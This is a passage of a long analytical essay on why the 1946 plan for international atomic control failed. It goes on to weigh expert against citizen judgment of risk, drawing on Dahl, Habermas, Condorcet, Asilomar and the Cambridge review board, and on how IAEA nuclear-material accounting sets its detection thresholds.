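In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished, newspapers reported that Soviet agents in Canada had been stealing atomic information. Support for international control fell among both politicians and the public. The scientists' movement was unprepared for the scandal, and later for Truman's appointment of Baruch. It also spent much of that year on the dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, which left it less time to examine the international plan.

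The hardest obstacle was the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. The Soviet Union had cut its army from about 500 divisions to 175 after the war. The Western powers had 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria, and about 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in western Europe outside Britain. American planners counted on the bomb to make up the difference. An agreement that abolished the bomb would have left the Soviet army where it was, while the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran.

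This is the best evidence for Morgenthau's view of the plan. Although the consultants could separate uranium from other metals, they could not treat the bomb as a separate issue from the balance of forces in Europe. Wu lists excessive American reliance on a technical control plan and a lack of attention to what the Soviet Union required among the distinctive features of the negotiations. The consultants had worked mainly on effectiveness, while Wu describes the diplomats' task as combining effectiveness with acceptability.

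### How much one failure can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it would probably have happened even if any one of its causes had been absent. They doubt that clearer and better informed policy would have saved the talks. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, or had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

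They also warn against inferring too much from the plan's failure. The episode is a single observation, and one large shock could have changed its course. Its outcome alone doesn't show whether such plans fail nine times in ten or half the time. They recommend studying the decisions within the episode, which provide many more observations, such as what officials believed in a given month and what changed their minds.

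The consultants are still at fault for misjudging politics, even though another cause would have been enough to make the plan fail. But critics can't blame the outcome on that misjudgment alone. Had the consultants understood politics as well as Morgenthau did, they would have written a different plan or none, and Stalin would probably still have built his bomb.

Treating politics as a technique explains the hopes for the plan better than it explains the plan's defeat. It explains why five able men believed that anyone who studied the facts would come to agree with them, and why they were confident that the order of the steps was a separate matter. But Stalin wanted a bomb and the Americans were reluctant to give theirs up first, and neither position came from a theory of politics, although the five men's mistake made the offer somewhat easier for Stalin to refuse.

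### What the authors thought later

Oppenheimer lost faith in the talks early, and by the middle of 1947 he was asking Frederick Osborn, who had succeeded Baruch, to withdraw the United States from them. *International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1948) begins with a story about Confucius, who meets a weeping woman in a forest where a tiger has eaten one member of her family after another. He asks why she doesn't move away, and she answers that the government there is so excellent. Like that government, the American proposals were excellent but gave little protection. Oppenheimer wrote that the tale often came to mind when he watched American efforts to turn atomic energy to good ends.

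He did not say that the proposals had been wrong, and he seems to have regretted the world's response more than his own design. In a lecture from the same period, which Reader Supported News reprints as *The Open Mind*, he called the main purpose of American atomic policy "totally frustrated". He still took pride in the proposals, though they had not quieted "the uneasy conscience".

Five years later the tone had changed. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled the impression in 1945 that the bomb might end great wars. He now compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He mainly asked the American government to speak frankly to its citizens about the weapons, and he offered no new scheme for an international authority.

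Lilienthal came much closer to accepting the objection. In *Change, Hope, and the Bomb* (1963) he argued that Americans, himself included, had treated the atom as separate from the rest of human affairs and had looked for one grand solution to it. He also thought they had expected scientists to solve human problems that their training did not equip them to solve. Although he had led the search for a comprehensive plan, he now preferred many modest steps, in politics and trade as much as in disarmament.

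His confession is strong evidence of the consultants' state of mind as they worked, but weaker evidence for the alternative of proceeding by modest steps. Governments did proceed that way after 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

### Morgenthau's change of emphasis

Defenders of the plan can point out that Morgenthau himself came to think that nuclear weapons required control by an authority above the states. The historian Campbell Craig traces this change in *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people accept a sovereign because without one anyone can kill anyone else, if only by attacking them in their sleep. Hobbes thought states could manage without a common ruler because they still protected their subjects. That reason no longer held after the hydrogen bomb, when even a government with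 the largest army in the world could not keep its citizens alive through a major war.

Morgenthau concluded in the early 1960s that a war that destroyed both sides could serve no national interest, so a theory of statecraft based on the national interest could no longer treat such a war as an instrument of policy. He had written in 1948 that lasting peace would need a world state, which could not exist until there was a world community to support it. The new weapons made the need for a world state far more urgent without doing anything to create that community.

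So he had not withdrawn his criticism of the consultants' method, because a goal can be necessary even if no one can achieve it. But his later view weakens the case of those who cite realism as a reason to dismiss such schemes and leave matters to experienced statesmen. If the statesmen cannot prevent a catastrophe in the long run either, their approach is no more practical. Kennan also moved some way towards the people he had mocked. In January 1950 he wrote a long memorandum urging the government to reconsider international control before it built the hydrogen bomb.

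Kenneth Waltz, the third realist in Craig's book, argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace without a higher authority, because no government will start a war it cannot survive. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, as he would expect, but eighty years is too short a time to tell whether the reason is deterrence or luck.

### What better statecraft could have changed

The missed chance with the least to lose came in 1944, before the plan existed, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control before anyone had used the weapon. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Soviet spies had already reported the project to Moscow, so telling the Soviets would have given away little, and it might have made the later offer look less like an ultimatum. Nobody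 can say whether Stalin would have responded, but in this case the physicist understood better than the two statesmen how an ally would react to the secrecy.

The United States would also have lost almost nothing by dropping its demand about the veto, since the right to punish a great power by majority vote was worth so little. In the summer of 1946, French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where they expected to agree more easily, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. The delegates' attempt shows that a technical forum can be a sensible political device, if the people who use it know that the political dispute still has to be settled.

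Another opening came in August 1947, when Gromyko showed some interest in quotas that would divide atomic plants among countries. The other delegates were tired of his reversals and did not pursue it. Shils thought they should have, even though it would probably have led nowhere. He concluded that part of the responsibility for the failure "also rests with us", since nobody could be sure such concessions were useless.

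The Soviet proposals of 11 June 1947 are a harder case. Under them, an international commission would have checked each country's accounts of nuclear material, visited declared plants periodically, and investigated when it had grounds for suspicion. The majority answered that this was an inadequate basis for control. The consultants had rejected this kind of inspection in 1946, though it was not very far from what most countries later accepted. A critic who objects to treating politics as a technique could say that the majority threw away an attainable agreement because it fell short of an ideal one.

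But the majority was right to doubt that the scheme would stop a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union was then building a reactor to make plutonium at a secret site in the Urals, and inspectors who normally visited only declared plants would have had no reason to go there. Moscow also wanted atomic weapons banned first, whether or not a system of inspection had been agreed. The Americans could have refused that ban and still offered to begin visits to declared plants on both sides while the argument about ownership went on. They would have kept their bombs in the meantime, and would have learned something about Soviet intentions from the response to the first inspectors' visa applications.

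## Who should judge how much risk is acceptable, experts or citizens?

The American government published its 1946 plan for atomic energy, but voters could not fully judge it because facts such as the number of American bombs were secret. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints parts of Robert Dahl's 1953 essay on this problem. Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian leader. He added that even without secrecy, atomic energy seemed to involve choices that much of the public could not understand.

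Dahl returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and asked whether such choices justify guardianship, in which the ruled cannot remove their rulers. In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), he gave one chapter to the case for guardianship and the next to his criticism of it.

### What guardians would need

The case for guardianship, or rule by experts, usually begins with doctors and pilots. People trust them with their lives, and most adults can remember misjudging their own interests, so it may seem odd not to trust experts to govern. Dahl (1998) points out in *On Democracy* that a supporter of guardianship can believe that everyone's interests count equally and still think experts would serve those interests better than the people themselves. Nuclear weapons look like the ideal case for guardianship, since few policies are as complex and none could kill as many people.

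Dahl replied that guardians would need moral understanding to choose the right ends, technical knowledge to reach them, and virtue, meaning the will to pursue the public good instead of their own. He tested American nuclear policy against these requirements in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture drawn from his book. He gave the lecture in Chile under General Pinochet's dictatorship.

Suppose Soviet missiles are already on their way to American cities. Deterrence has failed, and firing back would kill millions of Soviet civilians who had no part in the attack. In a 1983 pastoral letter, the American Catholic bishops held that firing at Soviet cities would be wrong even then. They also condemned starting a nuclear war on any scale, but were less precise about how much risk of war a government may run to deter one. An officer can estimate how many people a retaliatory strike would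 kill, but a career working with missiles gives no special insight into whether to order it. Dahl suspected that such a career might even dull a person's moral sense.

Technical knowledge is narrower than it looks, because specialists know one subject well and depend on untested assumptions about the rest. Dahl's example is the American decision in the 1970s to put several separately aimed warheads on each of many missiles. Critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to smaller missiles with one warhead each. Dahl chose this example because it suited his argument, and it doesn't show that laymen would plan better in general. He also cited a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that experts in many fields predicted little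 or no better than other people. That finding applies to forecasting, and much less to tasks such as repairing a reactor.

Even accurate forecasts would not settle the hardest choices. To put numbers on one of Dahl's examples, suppose one strategy carries a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 240 million Americans, and another a 40 percent chance of one that would kill a quarter of them. Both strategies have an expected loss of 24 million lives (0.1 × 240 million and 0.4 × 60 million). Someone who cares most about the country's survival will choose the second strategy, and someone who cares most about avoiding any nuclear war will choose the first, without either making a mistake that a specialist could correct.

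Experts can also be inconsistent about risk. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or a one in three chance of saving all 600, most chose to save the 200. When the researchers described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600 deaths, most chose the gamble. This reversal was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones. An official who words the options can therefore influence the decision, whether experts or citizens make it.

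Dahl doubted that guardians would be virtuous, citing Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and the record of twentieth-century dictatorships, whose leaders often claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. He also asked how guardianship would start and continue. If guardians choose their own successors, they may come to favour friends and relatives, but if someone else chooses them, the real power lies with whoever makes that choice.

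Shaveko objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop more than others, which casts doubt on giving everyone an equal vote. Dahl could accept that premise, because his argument requires only that nobody is so much better qualified that they should have complete and final authority over the rest. This is a strong argument against rule by guardians, but it leaves open how much power a government should delegate.

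### Delegating authority and losing it

Dahl repeats the old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". A patient, for example, may accept that a doctor knows the best treatment and still decide whether to have it. Unlike a doctor, a government can force its decisions on people who refuse them.

Dahl worried that people who delegate a decision could lose control of it without noticing. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he supposes that most people don't know enough even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. In that case, he writes, they have "alienated" their authority, or given it away, and guardians rule in practice even though elections continue. He thought Americans had already given away their authority over nuclear weapons.

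Even a president's control over nuclear weapons could be mostly formal. Dahl quotes an official who, from the Johnson to the Carter administration, was responsible for the "Football", the briefcase that holds the codes and options for a nuclear strike. The official said that new presidents received at most one memorandum about its contents and that, to his knowledge, none received a later briefing, although the contents kept changing. If he was right, a president with a few minutes to decide would have had the legal power to choose but would have depended on whoever wrote the options.

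Dahl's standard is hard to apply because understanding comes in degrees. Few legislators could check a reactor calculation themselves, but a legislature can hire rival engineers to check it and question them and the agency's engineers in public. It can also write a mandate that expires after five years, so that the agency has to justify itself to keep its powers. These methods fail when every competent engineer works for the agency or when the evidence is secret, and both were true of atomic weapons in 1946.

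### Three models of experts and politicians

In 1963 Jürgen Habermas described three ways for science and politics to work together. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goals, and scientists tell them what means are available. In the technocratic model, people believe that science can find the best solution to every problem, so politicians merely carry it out, according to *Technocratic Decision-Making in Times of Crisis?*, a study of Germany's response to the coronavirus. Habermas preferred the pragmatist model, in which scientists and politicians revise both goals and means as they talk, and neither group commands the other.

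A hypothetical town that floods illustrates the three models. Under the decisionist model, the council asks for protection against the worst flood in 500 years, and the engineers design a wall six metres high. Under the technocratic model, the engineers compare costs with expected damage, calculate that the wall should be four metres high, and the council approves it. Under the pragmatist model, the engineers explain that either wall would cut the town off from its harbour. The councillors had not realised how much they valued the harbour, so they ask about a lower wall with flood warnings and an evacuation plan. They could not have stated this goal at the start, because they did not yet know what they would have to give up to achieve the other goals.

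Habermas's criticism of governments that present public questions as technical ones was about more than bad decisions. He argued that elites do this to avoid public debate about values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. This is a form of depoliticisation, which means moving a contested choice into a technical form or forum where it is harder to challenge. If the engineers publish only the best height for the wall, a fisherman who objects because he values the harbour differently will seem to be disputing their arithmetic.

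*Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* says that the decisionist and technocratic models rest on an illusory separation of facts from values. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) agree that experts cannot give neutral recommendations, even about means, but complain that writers who favour democratic or pragmatist models often do not explain what researchers can contribute. They propose that researchers map several courses of action and their consequences, as the engineers do in the third version of the story, though someone still has to decide which courses to include.

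In *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, the political scientist Fritz Sager (2007) tried to test the models with a written survey of Swiss cantons, which run their own policies against alcohol abuse. He found that cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most adequate policies, and that cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more services. Overall, administrators with close ties to scientists did best. This is modest evidence for giving experts a large role, but Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and a canton can offer many services without reducing drinking. The cantons also broadly shared an aim, unlike people who disagree about nuclear deterrence.

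### The case for rule by the informed

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters' ignorance is a reason to give some of them less power. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, they wrong him, even if he is guilty. Like jurors, voters impose decisions on people who cannot escape them, and they have little reason to study the evidence because a single vote almost never changes the result. Brennan therefore defends epistocracy, a system that distributes political power partly according to knowledge.

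He considers several versions. A government could require voters to pass an exam, or give educated people extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861. It could also let everyone vote and take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population, with its actual mix of incomes, ages and races, would have voted if everyone had scored well.

Epistocracy need not amount to guardianship. It could have millions of voters who regularly dismissed the government, so Dahl's warnings about a small corrupt elite count less against it. But someone would still have to write the test of voters' knowledge. On nuclear power, the examiners might ask about deaths per unit of electricity or about past leaks, and each choice could favour a different side. They could ask only about undisputed facts, such as which party controls the legislature, but knowing those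 facts does not qualify anyone to judge the risks of a reactor.

People who failed the test might also lose protection. Dahl quotes Mill, who asked whether Parliament, elected without the working classes, ever looked at anything "with the eyes of a workingman". Brennan replies that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, not for their own interests, and that badly informed votes do not help the poor. The second point is fair, but an electorate without poor voters may never learn which policies hurt the poor. Britain gave many graduates a second vote until 1950, but only about a dozen seats depended on these votes, so we can learn little from this arrangement about how an epistocracy would work.

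The philosopher David Estlund replied to people who claim authority because of their knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about the danger of a laboratory does not by itself entitle an expert to close it. Brennan can reply that belonging to a majority does not entitle anyone to command either, so both sides still need an argument for what makes power legitimate.

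Robert Schmidt claimed that on urgent challenges such as climate change and the coronavirus, scientists should influence decisions more directly and quickly, without the delays of party politics. *The lesson learned from COVID-19 and the climate crisis*, a reply to him, accepts that politicians often ignore evidence that does not suit powerful interests, but argues that making scientists act as politicians would not help. The reply is convincing about who should make the final decision, though delegation can still let experts act first in an emergency.

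### When a majority is likely to be right

How far a crowd can make up for its members' ignorance is partly a mathematical question. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer. Suppose that three people each have a 70 percent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78 percent of the time, more often than any one member.

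If a group has an odd number of members *n*, and each is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ* over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

| Group | Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 experts | 70% | about 92% |
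| 11 citizens | 55% | about 63% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | over 99% |

The small panel of experts does much better than the small panel of citizens, but the large crowd does better than both. On average, about 551 of the 1,001 citizens will be right. That number typically varies by about 16 either way, so it will very rarely fall below the 501 needed for a majority. By the same arithmetic, if each citizen has only a 45 percent chance of being right, slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority will be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

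These figures assume that people err independently, which they seldom do. Suppose the newspapers report good evidence on 80 percent of questions, and each citizen is right on those 60 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent the newspapers mislead their readers, and each citizen is right only 35 percent of the time. Citizens are still right 55 percent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55). But the majority is now almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80 percent of the time overall. Adding more readers of the same newspapers will not improve that figure.

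Experts who trained together can have the same problem. If each of the 11 experts is right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the remaining fifth, where their shared theory fails, they still average 70 percent. But their majority is right only about 81 percent of the time, instead of the 92 percent it would reach if their errors were independent. A government that wants reliable advice may therefore gain more from a few experts with different training than from many who agree.

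The theorem also needs a right answer that does not depend on the vote, as there is to the question of whether a wall four metres high would have held back last year's flood. Whether a town should accept a slightly higher risk of cancer in return for cheaper electricity has no such answer, or at least none that researchers could check. A vote of 55 percent in favour shows what most residents prefer, but not whether the few who live beside the plant should bear the risk. Even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers think, nobody can measure how often voters or experts get them right, so nobody knows whether a larger vote makes the answer more or less reliable.

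### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

After 1945 Americans debated whether the United States should keep the secret of the atomic bomb, which was a question of preference, and whether it could, which was a question of fact. In August 1945 the Gallup poll found that about 85 percent of Americans approved of dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. It also found that roughly seven in ten wanted the United States to keep the secret of making atomic bombs instead of putting it under the United Nations. Yet most Americans expected other countries to work out how to make bombs sooner or later. These views are compatible, since a person may want to keep an advantage while it lasts. But the pollsters' question implied that there was one secret to keep, while many scientists were saying that other countries could discover the essentials for themselves.

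Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart reported on surveys from the summer of 1946 in *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948). Most people saw a real danger that someone would one day use atomic bombs against the United States, but few said they worried much about it, and some said they left such matters to the authorities. This resembles the loss of control that Dahl later described, although people who feel powerless may also see no point in worrying.

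Officials and scientists disagreed about how soon another country could build an atomic bomb. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that a country with good resources could catch up in three or four years. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, also estimated three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. As late as that July, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

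Groves relied heavily on the belief that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's rich uranium ore. But the Soviet Union used poorer ore and found more uranium in central Asia and eastern Europe. Groves knew more than almost anyone about building the American bomb, but he could not infer from this what a determined government would do with worse materials. The scientists had a better sense of how quickly competent colleagues could repeat the work.

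The episode supports listening to experts, since some of them made the best forecasts. It also shows how hard it is for citizens to decide which experts to defer to. Both Groves and his critics had excellent credentials, and the evidence that might have settled the matter was secret.

The political scientist Bruce Russett, who had advised the Catholic bishops on their letter, later argued in *Controlling the Sword* that the public has enough information to answer the key questions of national security, according to a review by the former arms negotiator Paul Warnke. Polls from the 1940s partly support him. Most people correctly expected the American monopoly to end, which was the fact that mattered most for deciding whether to seek international control, but they could not have known how soon it would end.

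### Gene splicing at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might infect people. In 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume.

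The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would require sealed cabinets, controlled airflow and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few kinds of experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

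Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves before an accident happens. No known outbreak has resulted from the experiments they discussed, and regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence of safety grew. Most of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, so the good record doesn't show that the precautions were necessary. Experts who began cautiously also proved able to change their minds when they learned more.

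The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda for a practical reason. A few days were hardly enough even for laboratory safety, and a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up a secret weapons programme that would later use gene splicing. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped it. Still, the participants made the problem manageable by defining it as one of accidents in well-meaning laboratories, which excluded the most dangerous users.

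The public was also mostly absent. The people who wanted to do the experiments largely decided what risk to accept, much as AI companies now set the thresholds at which their own safeguards apply. Journalists attended, which made the discussion more open, but people who lived near the laboratories had no vote.

In 1976, Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately dangerous gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Harvard scientists testified on both sides. The city council asked for a pause in the riskier work, and the city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked on gene splicing. They included a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a doctor, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

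The board met for about four months and listened to more than 75 hours of testimony and discussion. It also held a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research questioned each other in front of the members. This made the experts easier to judge, because a layman has little to go on when he hears only one confident biologist but can notice which questions each side avoids when two of them argue.

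In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with additional precautions. For example, it wanted laboratories to check that their weakened bacteria were the right strain, and the city to have its own committee to oversee the work. The council passed an ordinance along these lines in February. The research went ahead, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

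The board mostly agreed with the scientists but found some sensible additions. A critic could object that it delayed research for half a year and changed little, but residents who had distrusted Harvard could accept the decision more easily because people like them had examined the evidence. Weinberg had likewise thought that only society could accept the bargain that nuclear engineers offered.

Conditions in Cambridge were unusually favourable. The board had one proposal to judge, expert witnesses on each side, and a city council that could turn its advice into law. The laboratory could not easily leave, and Cambridge had no hostile rival that might use the pause to get ahead. Even a citizens' board that studied the 1946 atomic plan just as carefully could not have made Stalin accept its findings.

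### Nuclear weapons and democracy today

Nuclear strategy is much harder to open to citizens than gene splicing was. In every nuclear-armed state whose arrangements are known, the decision to use the weapons belongs to the executive, often to one person with a few officers as a check. Van Buuren examined in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) whether this follows from the weapons themselves or from governments' choices about them.

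The usual defence of deciding whether to use nuclear weapons without a debate is that a country under attack may have only minutes before incoming missiles destroy its weapons or its leaders. Van Buuren points out that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Congress could vote in that time. Some members have repeatedly proposed a law forbidding a president to strike first without a declaration of war, but Congress has not passed it. Even retaliation could often wait, since missiles on submarines would probably survive the first attack.

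She draws similar conclusions about secrecy. Governments hide costs and accidents as well as war plans, partly because they assume that deterrence works better when an enemy is uncertain. In her shorter article *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, she notes that only France and the United States publish how many warheads they have. Other governments could do the same, although some fear it would reveal a weakness.

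The weapons themselves also limit democratic control. Nobody can recall a missile or vote out a government in time to prevent the damage, and most of the people who would suffer from a nuclear war have no vote in the countries that might start it. Van Buuren calculates that even if every American and every Russian voted on such a war, only about 6 percent of humanity would have a say. She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is.

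Her argument about foreigners is the weaker part of the case, because it also applies to a dam that dries up a neighbouring country's river or to a country's carbon emissions. If a policy is undemocratic whenever it seriously harms people abroad, few large countries have a democratic energy policy. The argument about irreversible decisions is stronger, because voters restrain politicians mainly by punishing their mistakes at elections, and after a nuclear war there may be no politicians or voters left.

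Citizens could still decide many questions in advance, such as whether to promise never to strike first or whether to buy a new missile. In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl suggested that about a thousand citizens, chosen at random, spend a year studying one difficult issue with the help of scholars and then report to the public. Such a group would be large enough to represent most kinds of people. Unlike ordinary voters, its members would have a reason to learn about the issue, because each would have real influence.

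Governments have tried smaller versions on other technologies. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss the future of artificial intelligence in Europe. They questioned specialists and made recommendations, but no government had promised to adopt them. The Cambridge board, by contrast, considered a specific laboratory, and the council made the board's main recommendations law about a month after receiving them.

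## How much of nuclear inspection is technical and how much is political?

No citizens' panel can find out for itself whether a foreign government is hiding plutonium. Governments have given that job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA is much weaker than the authority Americans proposed in 1946, because it owns no mines or reactors.

Governments decided which countries would face full inspection before the inspectors began their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections mostly rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they let the agency apply safeguards to all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons under the treaty, and the agency may inspect only the plants they choose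 to list. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the agency checks only particular items there.

### From a declaration to a vote

A government first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and sends the agency the design of each plant. The operator keeps accounts, and inspectors check them against what they can count, weigh and sample. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they leave out mining, where the consultants of 1946 wanted control to start.

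The operator periodically draws up a balance. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 515 kg has 5 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the 5 kg, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly wrong.

The amount of missing material that matters depends on a threshold called the significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

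The agency also has timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should notice a loss. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks, and the plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months.

The agency's secretariat reports its findings to the Director General, who reports to a Board of 35 governments. The Board decides by majority, without a veto, whether a country is in non-compliance. It can then report the country to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The glossary defines the significant quantity to the kilogram, but defines non-compliance only as a violation of a state's safeguards agreement. It does not specify how serious the violation has to be.

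The IAEA's Board of Governors has used its freedom to decide what counts as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Director General called this a matter of serious concern, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance. A year later it did make one against Iran, which had hidden a far larger programme for 18 years and had cooperated less. Those differences could justify the different treatment, though South Korea's alliance with the United States probably also helped it. The Board's members had no formula for weighing these facts.

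### What accounting can detect

Japan designed its long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If the measurements at a plant of that size have a standard error of 1 percent, the yearly plutonium balance has a standard error of 80 kg. The balance will then be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three, even if no one has diverted any plutonium.

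Inspectors therefore need an alarm level. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of the years in which nothing is taken, they must set it about 1.65 standard errors above zero, at 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would still go undetected half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide the loss as to exaggerate it. Accounting alone has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is another 132 kg above the alarm level, or about 264 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities.

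In general, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is (*a* + *b*)σ, where σ is the standard error, *a* depends on how many false alarms they will tolerate, and *b* depends on the chance of detection they want. Changing either choice changes the smallest detectable loss, even for the same plant and instruments.

| False alarms in honest years | Chance of detection | Smallest loss detected | Significant quantities |
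|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 318 kg | 40 |
| 5% | 95% | 264 kg | 33 |
| 20% | 80% | 135 kg | 17 |

All of these amounts are far larger than a single bomb requires. With the alarm set at 132 kg, a theft of 8 kg would trigger it about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than it would go off with no theft. If inspectors lowered the alarm enough to catch 95 percent of such thefts, they would accuse an honest operator in about 94 years out of 100.

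Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this problem in a 1990 paper on plants that handle plutonium in bulk. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, he attributed the agency's difficulties to "technical and political obstacles", and the example contains both. The error of 80 kg comes from chemistry and instruments, although a government could reduce it by spending more on measurement. The multiplier of about 3.3 follows from statistics once someone has chosen 5 and 95 percent. But choosing those percentages is a policy decision, because it requires weighing the harm of missing a bomb against the harm of wrongly accusing a country.

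The 8 kg significant quantity is partly technical and partly political. Physics determines how much plutonium a given design needs, but the agency had to decide which design to assume and how much waste to allow for. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics say a skilled designer could use less. If the agency changed the significant quantity to 4 kg, the undetectable loss at this plant would rise from 33 significant quantities to 66, even though the mass of plutonium would be the same.

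Inspection deadlines mix physics and policy. Estimates of how long a state needs to convert nuclear material into bomb parts cautiously assume that it has already built and tested everything else for the bomb. But *Unsafeguardable* gives the agency's detection goal for separated plutonium as one month, so under that assumption a government could finish the parts before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that the agency may accept longer times in a state where it has found no undeclared activities, so the deadline depends partly on how far the agency trusts the government.

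More frequent accounting would help. If the operator drew up a balance every month with the same 1 percent error, each balance would cover 667 kg and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²), and the operator would have to keep stopping the plant to measure what was inside it. Someone who took a little each month could also go undetected if an instrument always read slightly high.

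Inspectors do not rely only on accounts of nuclear material. A thief would also have to get past the seals, the cameras and the staff who watch large plants closely, and a chance of being caught well below 95 percent may deter a government. The agency promises only credible assurance, not certainty. The largest policy decision in the example is to let a nation run such a plant at all.

### Iraq before 1991

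Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported that the declared material was there, and they were broadly right. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret bomb programme, some in other buildings at the same centre. They were trying to enrich uranium with large magnets, a method the Americans had used during the Second World War and then given up as inefficient.

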